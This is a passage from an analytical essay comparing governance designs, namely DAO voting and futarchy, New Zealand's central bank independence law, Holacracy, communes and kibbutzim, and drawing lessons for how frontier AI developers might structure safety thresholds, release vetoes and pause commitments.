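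Michael Lewellen of the security firm OpenZeppelin told The Defiant that the plan lacked adequate protections and appeared to be "a malicious attempt to steal funds" (*Compound community accuses notorious whale of engineering governance attack*). The group could answer that it had followed the rules and won the vote. Both descriptions may be accurate, because the rules allowed people to vote themselves control of other members' money. Compound's software only counted votes, whereas company law at least lets a court examine whether a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder is fair.

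The two sides settled within days. Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product* reports that the Golden Boys gave up the money in return for a product that would reward holders for locking up their tokens. The group had thus gained something by threatening the treasury. Other delegates drafted defences, including a longer process before proposals take effect.

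Smaller DAOs are cheaper to attack. According to a DL News headline, an attacker spent $1,808 in March 2026 to hold a project hostage. One remedy is to bar people from voting on payments to themselves, but a DAO can enforce this only if it knows who they are, and it usually has only their addresses.

### Quadratic voting needs real identities

Anonymity is also the main obstacle to quadratic voting, in which *n* votes on an issue cost *n*² credits. Members buy votes until the next one costs more than it is worth to them, so the number they buy reflects how much they care. A large minority with strong views can therefore defeat a nearly indifferent majority, and each extra credit a rich holder spends on an issue buys fewer additional votes.

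Under quadratic voting, somebody with 100 credits can buy 10 votes under one name, or 100 votes by dividing the credits among 100 false names. In general, *C* credits divided equally among *m* names buy √(*mC*) votes. Ordinary token voting doesn't have this problem, because 100 tokens carry 100 votes however many addresses hold them. This may be one reason why DAOs accept rule by the rich.

Checking identities fixes the problem but discourages people from voting. Only two of the 48 DAOs in Pahari and colleagues' sample checked them, and at one of these, Goldfinch, just 0.43% of the tokens were registered to vote. Quadratic voting is easier to use in a group whose members already know one another. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used it to rank bills competing for limited money. Even there, members could trade favours, because ten members casting one vote each use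 far fewer credits than one member casting ten.

### Letting markets choose

In futarchy, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000, members vote on a measure of success and use prediction markets to choose policies. Traders bet on what the measure will be if a policy is adopted and, in a separate market, on what it will be if the policy is rejected. The organisation adopts the policy if the first forecast is higher. Traders get their money back in the market whose condition doesn't occur.

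MetaDAO, which began in 2023 on the Solana blockchain, decides on proposals using the price of its own token. For each proposal, one market prices the token if the proposal passes and another prices it if the proposal fails. The software averages each price over several days, which limits the effect of last-minute attempts to move it, and passes the proposal only if the first average exceeds the second by a set margin. With a margin of 3%, a proposal would pass if the averages were $10.50 and $10. In 2024 MetaDAO's markets rejected one investor's offers to buy tokens from its treasury and accepted an offer from an investment fund, Colosseum. The mechanism can therefore be used to run a real treasury and choose between deals. It is much harder to know whether these decisions were good, because nobody can observe the price that would have followed the opposite decision.

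Optimism, another network built on Ethereum, ran a more controlled trial in 2025, hoping that rewarding accurate forecasts would produce better decisions than a closed committee. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, play-money markets and its usual Grants Council each chose five projects to receive 100,000 of its tokens. The trial compared their choices by how much the projects would increase the money deposited in services on Optimism and related networks.

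The markets' forecasts were far too high. A reply to *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* compared a forecast increase of about $239 million with an actual increase of about $31 million, and noted that rising asset prices could account for some of the actual increase. Traders who overestimate every project by the same factor can still rank them correctly, so the error doesn't prove that the markets chose badly. But five projects on each side are too few to show which method was better, and the traders used play money, so they had little to lose.

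*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* develops a deeper objection, that these markets measure what goes together with success, not what causes it. Suppose a token will be worth $120 in good times and $80 in bad times, which are equally likely, and a wasteful project would reduce either value by $5. If traders expect the project to have a 90% chance of passing in good times and a 10% chance in bad times, the token is worth $111 on average if the project passes and $84 if it is rejected, so the market favours a project that loses money. Choosing some policies at random would break the link between good times and approval, but members would have to accept some bad decisions to get better forecasts.

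Futarchy also leaves people with a lot of discretion. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) observes that a few people may decide how a market works and which values it reflects. Weidener and Shilina (2025) simulated futarchy on past proposals at VitaDAO, which funds research, and found that it agreed with the direction of every historical decision. That result is reassuring about the method but gives VitaDAO little reason to switch to it.

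### DAOs that handed power back

Several prominent DAOs have ended or suspended member control. Yuga Labs, which owns the Bored Ape Yacht Club collection, abandoned its DAO in 2025. Its chief executive called the DAO "sluggish, noisy and often unserious governance theater" (Cryptonewz, 2025). Jupiter, an exchange, froze its votes, citing a "breakdown in trust". ForkLog reports that Jupiter later extended the freeze into 2027, and that another DAO, Scroll, suspended its work after its leader left.

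Across, a service that moves money between blockchains, voted to become a company. Risk Labs' *The Bridge Across* (2026), a proposal by the service's developers, argued that Across had lost partnerships as a DAO because other businesses wanted a legal entity that could sign enforceable contracts. Holders could exchange their tokens for shares or sell them at 25% above the recent average price. But the planned minimum for getting shares was 250,000 tokens, worth about $10,000. One holder calculated that only 106 addresses had enough, many of them belonging to exchanges, large investors or the team. Another holder, who had lost about 98% of his investment, objected to being bought out just as the project was succeeding.

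The final proposal, set out in *The Bridge Across* (Lambur, 2026), kept roughly the same terms. It barred Risk Labs from voting with tokens in its custody but let its staff vote with their own. DefiLlama's *Across DAO* records 48.8 million votes in April 2026, with 91.5% in favour. The votes to end the DAO therefore represented less than 5% of the roughly one billion tokens. Shareholders who object to a cash merger of a Delaware company can often ask a court to set a fair price, but the proposal offered Across's small holders nothing similar.

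Proposals at other DAOs would keep the DAO but give some of its assets or powers to a legal body. In June 2026, a delegate at ENS proposed moving much of the DAO's treasury and daily control to a foundation with a full-time director and a five-member board, according to Castro (2026) in *ENS Proposal Signals Retreat from DAO Governance Model*. At Aave, a lending service, a proposed Cayman Islands foundation would hold trademarks, domain names and code, according to Jones (2026) in *Aave proposes Cayman foundation for DAO intellectual property*. Aave's plan is more modest because it is meant to give the DAO a legal owner for things that software can't hold.

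Investors disagree about what to conclude from the retreats. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, reports that Ali Yahya of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the industry had spent ten years learning that "direct democracy is a bad idea", but that he expects founders to reinvent DAOs. The retreats don't show that every part of the design failed. Developers gain power when a DAO closes, so their complaints about its inefficiency deserve some scepticism.

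### What an AI developer could copy

Public accounts and delays have the best record. Anyone can check what a DAO holds and pays, and can read a decision before it takes effect. In August 2026 the exchange Binance said it had spotted a suspicious proposal aimed at a $1.2 million treasury with less than 48 hours to go, and had helped to stop it (Faridi, 2026, *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*). A delay helps only if someone is watching and someone can cancel the decision.

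Madhwal and colleagues describe two emergencies. In 2021 Compound's members approved a faulty update that handed out tokens by mistake, and the repair had to go through the same slow process as the update. In 2023 Aave paused the affected markets as soon as it learned of a security flaw, and left the recovery to an ordinary vote. Aave's arrangement seems better because it lets a few people stop something quickly but requires a wider group to decide what happens next.

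A frontier AI developer could use the same division for model releases. Its systems could enforce a safety committee's veto by blocking any release that lacks the committee's digital signature. Any two members could pause a release for 72 hours, and only the board could extend the pause. Engineers who run the systems could still override this block, just as Ethereum's developers could rewrite the ledger, so the company should automatically send outside evaluators a record of every override.

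The company could also delay changes to its charter by publishing the exact text 30 days before it takes effect and letting its trust or foundation cancel the change during that time. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund could keep public accounts that list each grant as they pay it, which would reveal few commercial secrets.

Tradable votes would be a mistake, because a rival or a foreign government could buy them through intermediaries. Quadratic voting could help staff rank safety projects, since the company already knows each voter's identity. Futarchy based on the share price would reward profit, and no market can pay out on a catastrophe that its traders don't survive. Markets could still help with narrower questions, such as whether evaluators will find a serious flaw within 90 days. In *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025), Geodesic, an AI safety start-up, announced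 a plan to choose its research projects with the help of prediction markets.

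## Independence tied to a measurable target

Under futarchy, members agree on a measure of success and markets choose the policies. New Zealand set up its central bank in a similar way in 1989, except that an appointed governor chose the policies and could lose the job if the bank missed its target. Lawmakers rarely turn an economic theory into a structure of government this directly, and there are now more than thirty years of results.

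### Why nobody believed the promise

When prices rise faster than people expected, wages that are already set buy less. Hiring becomes cheaper for employers, so unemployment falls for a while. A government can therefore gain by promising low inflation, waiting until people have set wages based on that promise, and then breaking it. Economists call this the time-inconsistency problem, because the policy that was best to announce is no longer the best one to carry out once wages are set.

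Suppose people expect inflation of *e* percent, and the government values actual inflation of *p* percent at 8(*p* − *e*) − *p*². The first term is the gain from surprising people, and the second is the harm from inflation.

| | Government delivers 0% | Government delivers 4% |
|---|---|---|
| People expect 0% | 0 | +16 |
| People expect 4% | −32 | −16 |

The government's best choice is 4%, whatever people expect. People work this out and expect 4%, so the surprise disappears and the country ends up at −16. Everybody would prefer the 0 at the top left, but the government can't reach it by making a promise it would gain from breaking.

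*Optimal contracts and inflation targets revisited*, a working paper from Sweden's central bank, traces this explanation of high inflation to work by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott in 1977 and by Guillermo Calvo, Robert Barro and David Gordon soon afterwards. Economists had also come to think that higher inflation could not permanently lower unemployment, a view Christainsen identifies as the main theme of the research behind New Zealand's law. If this view is correct, a country gives up little by taking the choice away from politicians.

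### New Zealand's agreement with its governor

According to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, the country's central bank, laws passed between 1936 and 1964 variously required it to pursue welfare, production, trade, employment and stable prices. With so many aims, nobody could say whether it had failed. Don Brash, governor from 1988 to 2002, recalls in *Reserve Bank Governor* that governments had closely directed the bank, often for short-term political purposes.

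The Reserve Bank Act of 1989 made price stability the only objective of monetary policy and required the finance minister and the governor to agree publicly on what that meant. Their first Policy Targets Agreement, which the New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices* (1990) printed that March, called for inflation between 0% and 2% by the end of 1992. The elected government thus kept a say over the goal, and the governor alone decided how to reach it.

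*Legislating for independence*, in New Zealand's official encyclopedia, Te Ara, describes the remaining parts. The bank had to publish its projections and explain its policy. The government could override the agreed target in extreme circumstances, but only openly, so voters would know whom to blame. A governor who missed the target could be dismissed.

The power to dismiss a governor for poor results was unusual. Governments elsewhere could typically remove a governor only for serious personal failings, such as a criminal conviction, according to *Time for parliament to reform the governance of the Reserve Bank* (2015), a post on the New Zealand economics blog Croaking Cassandra. Another post on the blog, *Thinking about the MPC*, explains that the Act made the bank's board a body designed almost solely to hold the governor to account. The board could recommend dismissal, and the minister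 could act on it.

### Walsh's contract

In *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, the economist Carl Walsh (1995) showed that, in a simple model, tying a central banker's rewards to inflation leads the banker to choose the best policy. In the example above, the contract would charge the banker 8 for every point of inflation. This cancels the gain of 8 from each extra point of surprise inflation, so the banker chooses 0% and people can believe a promise to do so.

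Walsh's contract also lets the banker respond to events. If an oil shock raises the value of an extra point of inflation from 8 to 10 for one year, a banker without the contract chooses 5% instead of 4%, and a banker with it chooses 1% instead of 0%. Both raise inflation by one point, but the contract removes the permanent 4%. A law requiring zero inflation would also remove the 4%, but it would prevent the banker from responding to the shock.

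Walsh (1995), in *Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an Optimal Central Bank Contract?*, interpreted the Act as a rule for dismissing the governor, whose pay did not depend on results. The best such rule dismisses the central banker when inflation exceeds a critical level that allows for supply shocks and errors in the price index. Walsh found that the Act had essentially this structure, but that the government's power to renegotiate the target was a weakness because it gave the government an incentive to set the critical level too high.

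Governments did renegotiate the terms, but the changes were small and public. After the 1990 election, a new government gave Brash an extra year to reach the target. The upper limit rose from 2% to 3% in 1996, still far below the inflation that the Act was meant to end. Another change of government led to a new agreement in 1999, and Scoop's *Policy Targets Agreement* records that it replaced one barely two years old.

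### Did independence lower inflation?

Annual inflation in New Zealand passed 18% in 1987, partly because of a new sales tax. It was about 7% when parliament passed the Act in December 1989, and below 2% by the end of 1991. Much of the fall came before the Act, although some of that was because the tax dropped out of the yearly comparison. Unemployment rose above 10% in the early 1990s. The theory implies that inflation could have fallen without many job losses if everybody had believed the new target at once, so the law alone evidently didn't make the target credible.

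Comparisons between countries seemed to support independence. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) examined sixteen developed countries, using average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Countries whose politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation, but the paper found little evidence that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates.

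But independence and low inflation may share a cause. A public that hates inflation, as Germans did after the hyperinflation of 1923, may both demand an independent central bank and punish any government that lets prices rise. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* suggests that independence may be only the proximate reason for low inflation. It also questions how researchers turned legal provisions into scores, and objects that some samples mix years of fixed and floating exchange rates, even though central banks behave quite differently under the two.

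Comparing New Zealand with itself over time avoids some of these problems. But voters tired of inflation may also elect governments that pass such laws. By 1993 Canada, Britain, Sweden and Australia had inflation targets too, and almost three decades of low inflation followed in many rich countries. It is hard to tell how much of that came from the targets, since so many countries changed policy at about the same time.

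Turkey's central bank is independent in law, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. He dismissed the third, Naci Ağbal, two days after Ağbal raised the main rate to 19%. Ağbal's successor cut rates, and official inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Energy prices were rising worldwide, but few other countries had inflation close to that level.

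The United States has had a milder conflict. In August 2025, after months of demanding lower interest rates, President Donald Trump announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. The law allows dismissal only for cause, and Trump cited alleged mortgage fraud, which Cook denied. Such a law therefore protects officials only if someone independent of the president decides whether the cause is real.

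### From one governor to a committee

New Zealand later changed almost every part of the 1989 design except the inflation target. The NZ Herald reported that the 2018 agreement with the incoming governor, Adrian Orr, kept the target range of 1% to 3% but added support for "maximum sustainable employment". A committee, rather than the governor alone, would set interest rates. Parliament put the changes into law in the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Monetary Policy) Amendment Act 2018*. The finance minister would also set the target alone, after receiving published advice, according to Croaking Cassandra's *On the new PTA*.

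A committee is less likely to repeat one person's mistake, but it makes dismissal for poor results harder to justify, since no single member caused them. Adding a second aim also makes dismissal harder to justify, because a bank that misses its inflation target can say it was supporting employment. A later government removed the employment aim in December 2023.

The largest breach came in 2022, when inflation reached 7.3%, more than twice the upper limit. The government reappointed Orr that November. It could point out that the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had pushed up prices almost everywhere. But if a government will reappoint a governor when inflation is at 7%, the threat of dismissal is weak. Governments can also use funding to put pressure on an independent body, and Orr resigned in March 2025 during a dispute with a later government over the bank's funding.

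The consequences were mild, but the target made the failure obvious because everyone could see the number, the limit and who was in charge.

### Risk thresholds as targets

Frontier AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities in a model would call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets four thresholds for these abilities. Two concern help with chemical or biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage, and one concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic would breach the policy by failing to do what it requires after a threshold is crossed, not by crossing the threshold itself.

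| | New Zealand, 1989 Act | Anthropic, 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the target or threshold | Finance minister and governor, in a public agreement | Chief executive and a designated safety officer propose it; the board approves it after consulting the trust |
| Who measures | Mainly the national statistics agency | Company staff, with outside review in some cases |
| Who may change it | Minister and governor; the government alone by open override | The same people who set it |
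| Who decides what to do | The governor | The chief executive and the safety officer |
| What follows a breach | Criticism, possible dismissal | Investigation and correction by the company |

The policy also gives the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a limited veto. If the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, both the board and the trustees must approve its risk report. But the board need only consult the trustees before amending the policy, so it could remove this veto without their consent. The safety committee of OpenAI's foundation can halt a release however the company justifies it.

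A company that sets its own targets can easily change one after missing it, whereas the governor of New Zealand's central bank could not widen the inflation target alone. In 2024, Anthropic openly disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. The delay was trivial, and more time may well have improved the tests.

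### A promise to pause

A developer's promise to stop at a threshold is time-inconsistent for much the same reason as a promise of low inflation. While the threshold is far away, the company gives up little by making the promise, which helps it win trust and recruit staff. It has the most to lose from keeping the promise when the model is ready and rivals are close.

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with plans it expects to carry out on its own and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It still commits to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a dangerous model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, pointed out in *Responsible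 Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if others made no similar commitments.

Nine months later, Anthropic met its threshold for automated research. This threshold is the most like an inflation target because one way of meeting it is numerical. AI must plausibly be a substantial cause of a doubling in the pace of progress. If a model's effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means growth of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year. The company's filing of 10 November based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

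This pace is much harder to measure than prices. METR calculated from Anthropic's private August report that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.97. If normal growth is ninefold, that means 76-fold growth, compared with 81-fold if the pace had exactly doubled, and the difference is far too small to measure reliably. METR's later estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3. Economists seldom disagree that widely about price indexes.

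Anthropic was right to let expectations count, since a developer that waits for proof may get it too late. Central banks also act on forecasts, because interest rate changes take a year or more to affect prices. But New Zealand's central bank publishes its forecasts, so anyone can later check them against what happened. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models, and Anthropic did not state in the filing how much acceleration it expected or when.

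On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up part of its lead for safety. However, management chose the length of the delay, and no outsider could have required one.

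Anthropic's case for dropping the unconditional promise has no close parallel in central banking. New Zealand benefits from low inflation even if Australia's is high, but a developer that pauses alone may let less careful companies take the lead. A law that binds all developers could solve that problem, at least within one country, but giving more power to a trust or safety officer doesn't. Amodei proposes such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his call for "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

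### What a developer could borrow

Walsh's contract itself would work badly for AI developers. A bonus for low measured risk would reward managers for testing less thoroughly, because a model looks safer when testers fail to draw out its full abilities. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its own tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out those abilities. A central bank governor has no comparable way to lower the official price index. Dismissing someone after an AI catastrophe would also be little use, because the damage might be permanent, whereas high inflation can come down the next year.

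The separation of roles would transfer better. A developer and its trust or foundation could publicly agree on thresholds, and outside evaluators could decide whether a model has crossed them. To deal with time inconsistency, any loosening of a threshold could apply only to models whose training starts at least six months after the change. Managers could still correct a badly written rule, but not for the model they were about to release.

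New Zealand's public override is worth copying too. No rule written in 2026 will fit every model, and a developer with no lawful way around a bad threshold will be tempted to reinterpret it quietly. The policy could let the board exceed a threshold for 90 days if the directors publish their reasons and individual votes. The trustees or foundation would then know which directors to question, and could replace them before the board voted on an extension.

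## Shared authority and the freedom to leave

New Zealand's 1989 law put one governor in charge of interest rates, so everybody knew whom to blame. Some organisations have instead divided authority among all their members. This lets the people who know the work make the decisions, and a board can rely less on one chief executive. But members of a company or a commune can usually leave, and those with the best alternatives have the most reason to do so.

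### How Holacracy works

Brian Robertson, a software developer, created a system called Holacracy at his company, Ternary, and then offered it to others. Lee and Edmondson (2017), in *Self-managing organizations*, describe it as one of the first complete systems of this kind that a company can adopt, and report that hundreds of organisations had adopted it.

The system's rulebook, the Holacracy Constitution, replaces jobs with roles. A role can have a purpose, ongoing duties, and property that only the people filling it control, such as the company's website. One person usually fills several roles. They can make any decision that serves one of their roles without asking a boss, unless the decision breaks a rule, spends money without authorisation, or interferes with something controlled by people in another role.

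Roles belong to circles, which are groups with a common purpose, and small circles belong to larger ones. Each circle's lead sets priorities, assigns people to roles and can remove them from those roles. The lead resembles a manager but can't rewrite the roles alone. The circle's members elect a representative to the larger circle, a facilitator to run meetings, and a secretary, who keeps the records and settles disputes about what the rules mean.

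A circle changes its roles and policies in governance meetings. Suppose the person in charge of marketing proposes that nobody may email customers without marketing's approval. She must first describe a real problem that the rule would have reduced, such as a customer who received two contradictory offers. The others ask questions and then react one at a time, without debate. She may amend the proposal before the facilitator asks each person for objections.

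The person in charge of deliveries objects that warnings about late parcels would have to wait for approval. His objection counts only if he can argue four things:

- the rule would make the circle worse at its work;
- it would hinder one of his own roles;
- the problem doesn't already exist;
- the harm is certain, or could become serious before the circle had time to adapt.

His objection passes. An objection based only on the belief that marketing already has too much power would fail the second test. The facilitator checks only that the objector has a reasoned argument on each point, and may not reject an argument for being inaccurate. The objector and the proposer then look for an amendment that satisfies both, in this case an exemption for delivery warnings. The circle adopts the proposal once no valid objection remains.

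Nobody votes on the proposal. One person with a relevant reason can hold it up, but dislike alone can't stop it, however many people share it. Croke, a critic whom Voyles quotes, complains that someone could "continually object to things and literally get nothing done". The rules address this by requiring the facilitator to drop an objection if the objector isn't trying in good faith to resolve it. If a proposal stays stuck, the facilitator can also declare a breakdown and start judging the logic of people's arguments. But this gives the facilitator a lot of power just when the members disagree most.

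Whoever adopted the Holacracy constitution, typically the chief executive, can also amend or repeal it by the same authority. Employees have real decision rights under Holacracy, but only as long as the owners and the chief executive allow it.

### Zappos and Medium

Zappos, an online shoe seller owned by Amazon, began adopting Holacracy in 2013. Its chief executive, Tony Hsieh, had noticed that productivity per person rises as cities grow but had fallen as Zappos grew, and he hoped self-organisation would reverse the company's decline in productivity.

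In March 2015 Hsieh told staff that the change was taking too long and offered at least three months' pay to anyone who left by the end of April. According to HR Dive, those who accepted had to be in good standing. They also had to state that they had read a book recommending companies without managers and disagreed with it, or that they were not reading it. Fortune (2015) reported that about 210 of the 1,500 employees, or 14%, accepted the offer. Zappos then made a separate offer to other employees, many of them in technology (Snyder, 2015, *Even more Zappos employees are being offered money to leave*). By January 2016, 18% of the staff had left.

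Both dislike of Holacracy and the offer of three months' pay gave employees reason to leave, though many articles treated these departures as a verdict on the system. Fred Mossler, a Zappos executive, asked how many people at any other company would accept the same deal. Business Insider reported that about 85% of the company had already begun the change when the offer came, so most employees had some idea of what they were accepting or rejecting. Managers had the most to lose, yet Quartz's *Zappos only lost 7% of its managers in its recent employee exodus* shows that they left at half the overall rate. But some of those who stayed may have disliked Holacracy and had no better job to go to.

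Holacracy demanded a lot of Zappos employees. In *Beyond the Holacracy Hype* (2016), Ethan Bernstein and colleagues counted 7.4 roles per employee, where each person had previously had one job. Each role carried about three and a half responsibilities, so an employee had roughly 25 to keep track of. They concluded that most large companies should adopt parts of self-management where adaptability matters more than reliability, instead of applying it everywhere. One co-author was John Bunch, whom HBR IdeaCast (2016) introduced as the leader of Holacracy's adoption at Zappos. His involvement gave the researchers unusually good access but also a reason to judge the system favorably, which makes their caution more persuasive.

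The publishing platform Medium gave up Holacracy in 2016, after about three years. *Why is it so hard to change how we manage ourselves?* (The Meridian Star, 2016) quotes Andy Doyle, Medium's head of operations, as saying that "Holacracy was getting in the way of the work." In a piece quoted by Fortune (2016), he denied that the system had failed but wrote that it had become "a small but persistent tax" on the company's effectiveness. His main complaints were that large projects across several circles were hard to coordinate, that writing down every responsibility discouraged people from helping outside their roles, and that Holacracy's reputation put off recruits.

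Zappos changed course more gradually. It began to treat circles as small businesses that had their own budgets and could sell services to one another. By 2020 it had brought back managers and dropped much of the procedure. In both companies, the people at the top introduced the system and later changed it without needing employees' consent.

### Hierarchy without titles

Lee and Edmondson compare Zappos with Morning Star, a tomato processor, and Valve, a video game company. All three abolished the ordinary relationship between manager and subordinate, but they divided other decisions very differently.

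| Decision | Zappos | Morning Star | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to do the work | Employees | Employees | Employees |
| Who is responsible for what | The circle, in governance meetings | Employees, in yearly contracts with one another | Each project team |
| Personnel | Human resources leaders and senior staff hire and dismiss | Teams start the process; an elected committee settles pay | Employees evaluate one another |
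| Strategy | The Holacracy rules leave it to the company | The founder | Whichever projects attract enough staff |

At Zappos, people who kept the power to hire and dismiss could still affect everyone's behaviour, even if they never gave an order. Former senior managers could also keep their influence after losing their titles.

Valve had fewer written rules, and influence there depended more on popularity. A former employee said it "felt a lot like high school", with popular kids who had acquired power. Jo Freeman, an American feminist, had described the same problem around 1970 in women's groups that rejected formal leadership. Friends who talked outside meetings ended up making the decisions, and since they held no office, nobody could vote them out. Holacracy's heavy paperwork is partly an answer to this, because everyone can look up who may decide what.

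Evidence on results is still limited. Lee and Edmondson suggested comparing companies that adopt Holacracy with similar ones that don't, but most of the evidence available to them came from case studies, often of companies chosen because they were famous.

### New Harmony: seven constitutions in two years

Commune members share their property and daily lives as well as decisions at work, so a dispute about authority is harder to escape without leaving the commune.

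Robert Owen, a wealthy Welsh mill owner, bought the town of New Harmony, Indiana, in 1825 to show that people could live without private property or competition. He invited almost anyone, but excluded Black people from full membership. About 800 people arrived within months. The first constitution, in May 1825, set up a "preliminary society" to last up to three years. A committee governed it, and members received credit at the store according to their work.

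Owen soon left for Britain. When he returned in January 1826, he decided the members were ready for full equality, and in February they adopted a constitution that gave everyone the same food, clothing and housing regardless of what they did. Within about two weeks they asked Owen to take charge for a year. Some members broke away to form their own communities, and others kept reorganising what was left. By a common count, New Harmony had seven constitutions before Owen gave up in 1827.

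New Harmony's problems began before its constitutions, since the members had not agreed on much when they wrote them. Owen's son Robert Dale Owen remembered the members as a mixture of idealists, "lazy theorists" and a few swindlers. Skilled workers were scarce, and they received no more for their work than people who did very little. Elkins and colleagues found that easy amendment helped national constitutions last, but it could not give New Harmony the carpenters and farmers it lacked. Owen also still owned the land, so the members were writing rules for property that wasn't theirs.

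### Why some communes lasted

Religious communes generally lasted much longer than secular ones. In earlier work on 200 nineteenth-century American communes, the anthropologist Richard Sosis found that 39% of religious communes but only 6% of secular ones were still going after 20 years. If the risk of closing had been the same every year, about 5% of the remaining religious communes and 13% of the remaining secular ones would have closed each year.

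Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, examined whether the demands communes made of their members could explain how long the communes lasted. They collected records on 83 communes, 30 religious and 53 secular, and counted the sacrifices each required, such as giving up alcohol, meat, personal possessions or contact with outsiders. Religious communes required more than twice as many as secular ones. Religious communes that required more sacrifices lasted longer, but extra requirements made no clear difference among secular communes.

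They were testing the theory that a demanding requirement reveals who is committed. Suppose membership is worth 5 to anybody, and a strict dress code is a burden of 2 to a believer and 8 to a sceptic. The believer gains 3 by joining and the sceptic loses 3, so only believers join, and they can trust one another to work without supervision. A secular commune could impose the same dress code, but it would need members who also saw some point in it. Otherwise the burden would be 8 for everyone, and the rule would drive everyone away.

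These results do not prove that strict rules cause communes to survive. A group that is already devoted can impose rules that a less devoted group would reject, and a commune that lasts has more time to accumulate rules. Survival is also a poor measure of success if members wanted only a few good years there, or if a domineering leader made it hard to leave.

Later studies with larger samples had more mixed results. Bader, Mencken and Parker, in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, followed 454 modern American communes from 1995. After controlling for other differences, they found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival, but a commune's population, its age and whether it owned its land did. Thies, in *The Success of American Communes*, examined 281 communes founded between 1683 and 1937 and found that belonging to certain religious sects, inducing commitment and letting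 members keep some private property all helped. Communes may therefore not need their members to share everything.

### Kibbutzim: equal pay as insurance

The Israeli kibbutzim are a better test of sharing, because there are hundreds of them and their members have always known what they could earn elsewhere. The first was founded in 1910, and for most of the twentieth century the members of a kibbutz owned its property together and shared its income equally, whatever their jobs.

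*The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2008), an economist's study, explained this as the result of equal sharing working as insurance, whereas many observers credited socialist belief. Young people who joined did not know whether they would become successful engineers or fall ill. Equal pay protected them from the worse outcome, but those who proved talented could earn more elsewhere. The kibbutz's common property kept them from leaving, because anyone who left lost their share.

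Suppose half the members could eventually earn 10 outside and the other half could earn 4. The average is 7, and common property adds some amount for each member.

| Common property adds | Equal share | Do high earners stay for it? | Best the kibbutz can pay if it must keep them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | Yes | 10 to everyone |
| 1 | 8 | No | 10 to high earners, 6 to the others |
| 0 | 7 | No | 10 to high earners, 4 to the others |

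In general, if high earners can make *H* outside and low earners *L*, equal sharing holds only if common property adds at least (*H* − *L*) / 2 per member. So if a kibbutz becomes poorer or outside salaries rise, it can abandon equality without anyone changing their beliefs.

Both happened from the 1980s onward. Kibbutzim had borrowed heavily to build houses and expand their factories, and a 1985 government programme against inflation suddenly made the loans very expensive. How badly a kibbutz suffered depended largely on when it had borrowed. Richer kibbutzim had guaranteed the debts of poorer ones, but a settlement with the banks and the government ended this, and each kibbutz had to rely on its own wealth. Meanwhile, Israel's technology companies were beginning to pay skilled people well.

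More than a fifth of kibbutz members left between 1983 and 1995, while the kibbutzim still shared equally. Abramitzky linked census records from those two years and found that members who had finished high school were about 10 percentage points more likely to leave than those who hadn't. Leavers went on to earn more than similar people who had always lived in cities. New members tended to have earned less before joining than people who stayed in the city, although kibbutzim screened applicants to prevent this.

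Many kibbutzim then began to pay members partly according to what they earned. In Abramitzky's 2007 draft, which covers 184 kibbutzim, one with wealth a standard deviation above average had a 24% chance of keeping fully equal pay, compared with 12% for an average one. Kibbutzim in Artzi, the more socialist of the two main movements, were also more likely to stay equal, but ideology alone accounted for 6% of the differences in equality between kibbutzim, compared with 14% for wealth alone.

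That comparison probably understates the role of belief. Abramitzky measured it by movement and by votes for socialist parties, which are weak evidence of how much a particular engineer cared about equality. Together, the two measures left 83% of the variation unexplained. Still, the more socialist movement has lost its strongest advantage. Getz and Goldemberg (2026), who survey kibbutzim for the University of Haifa, found that, at the end of 2025, only 11% of the former Artzi kibbutzim kept a cooperative model or a closely related one, compared with 12% in the former rival movement. Among religious kibbutzim the figure was 20%, but these had also avoided the debt crisis, so faith may not be the reason.

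Overall, 33 kibbutzim, or 12.5%, still followed these models, down from the 29% that the Jerusalem Institute reported for about 2013. Four of the 33 had already decided to change. Most of the other kibbutzim still differ from ordinary villages, usually guaranteeing every member a minimum income. They have kept part of the insurance while paying members who could leave enough to stay.

### When an AI developer's staff can leave

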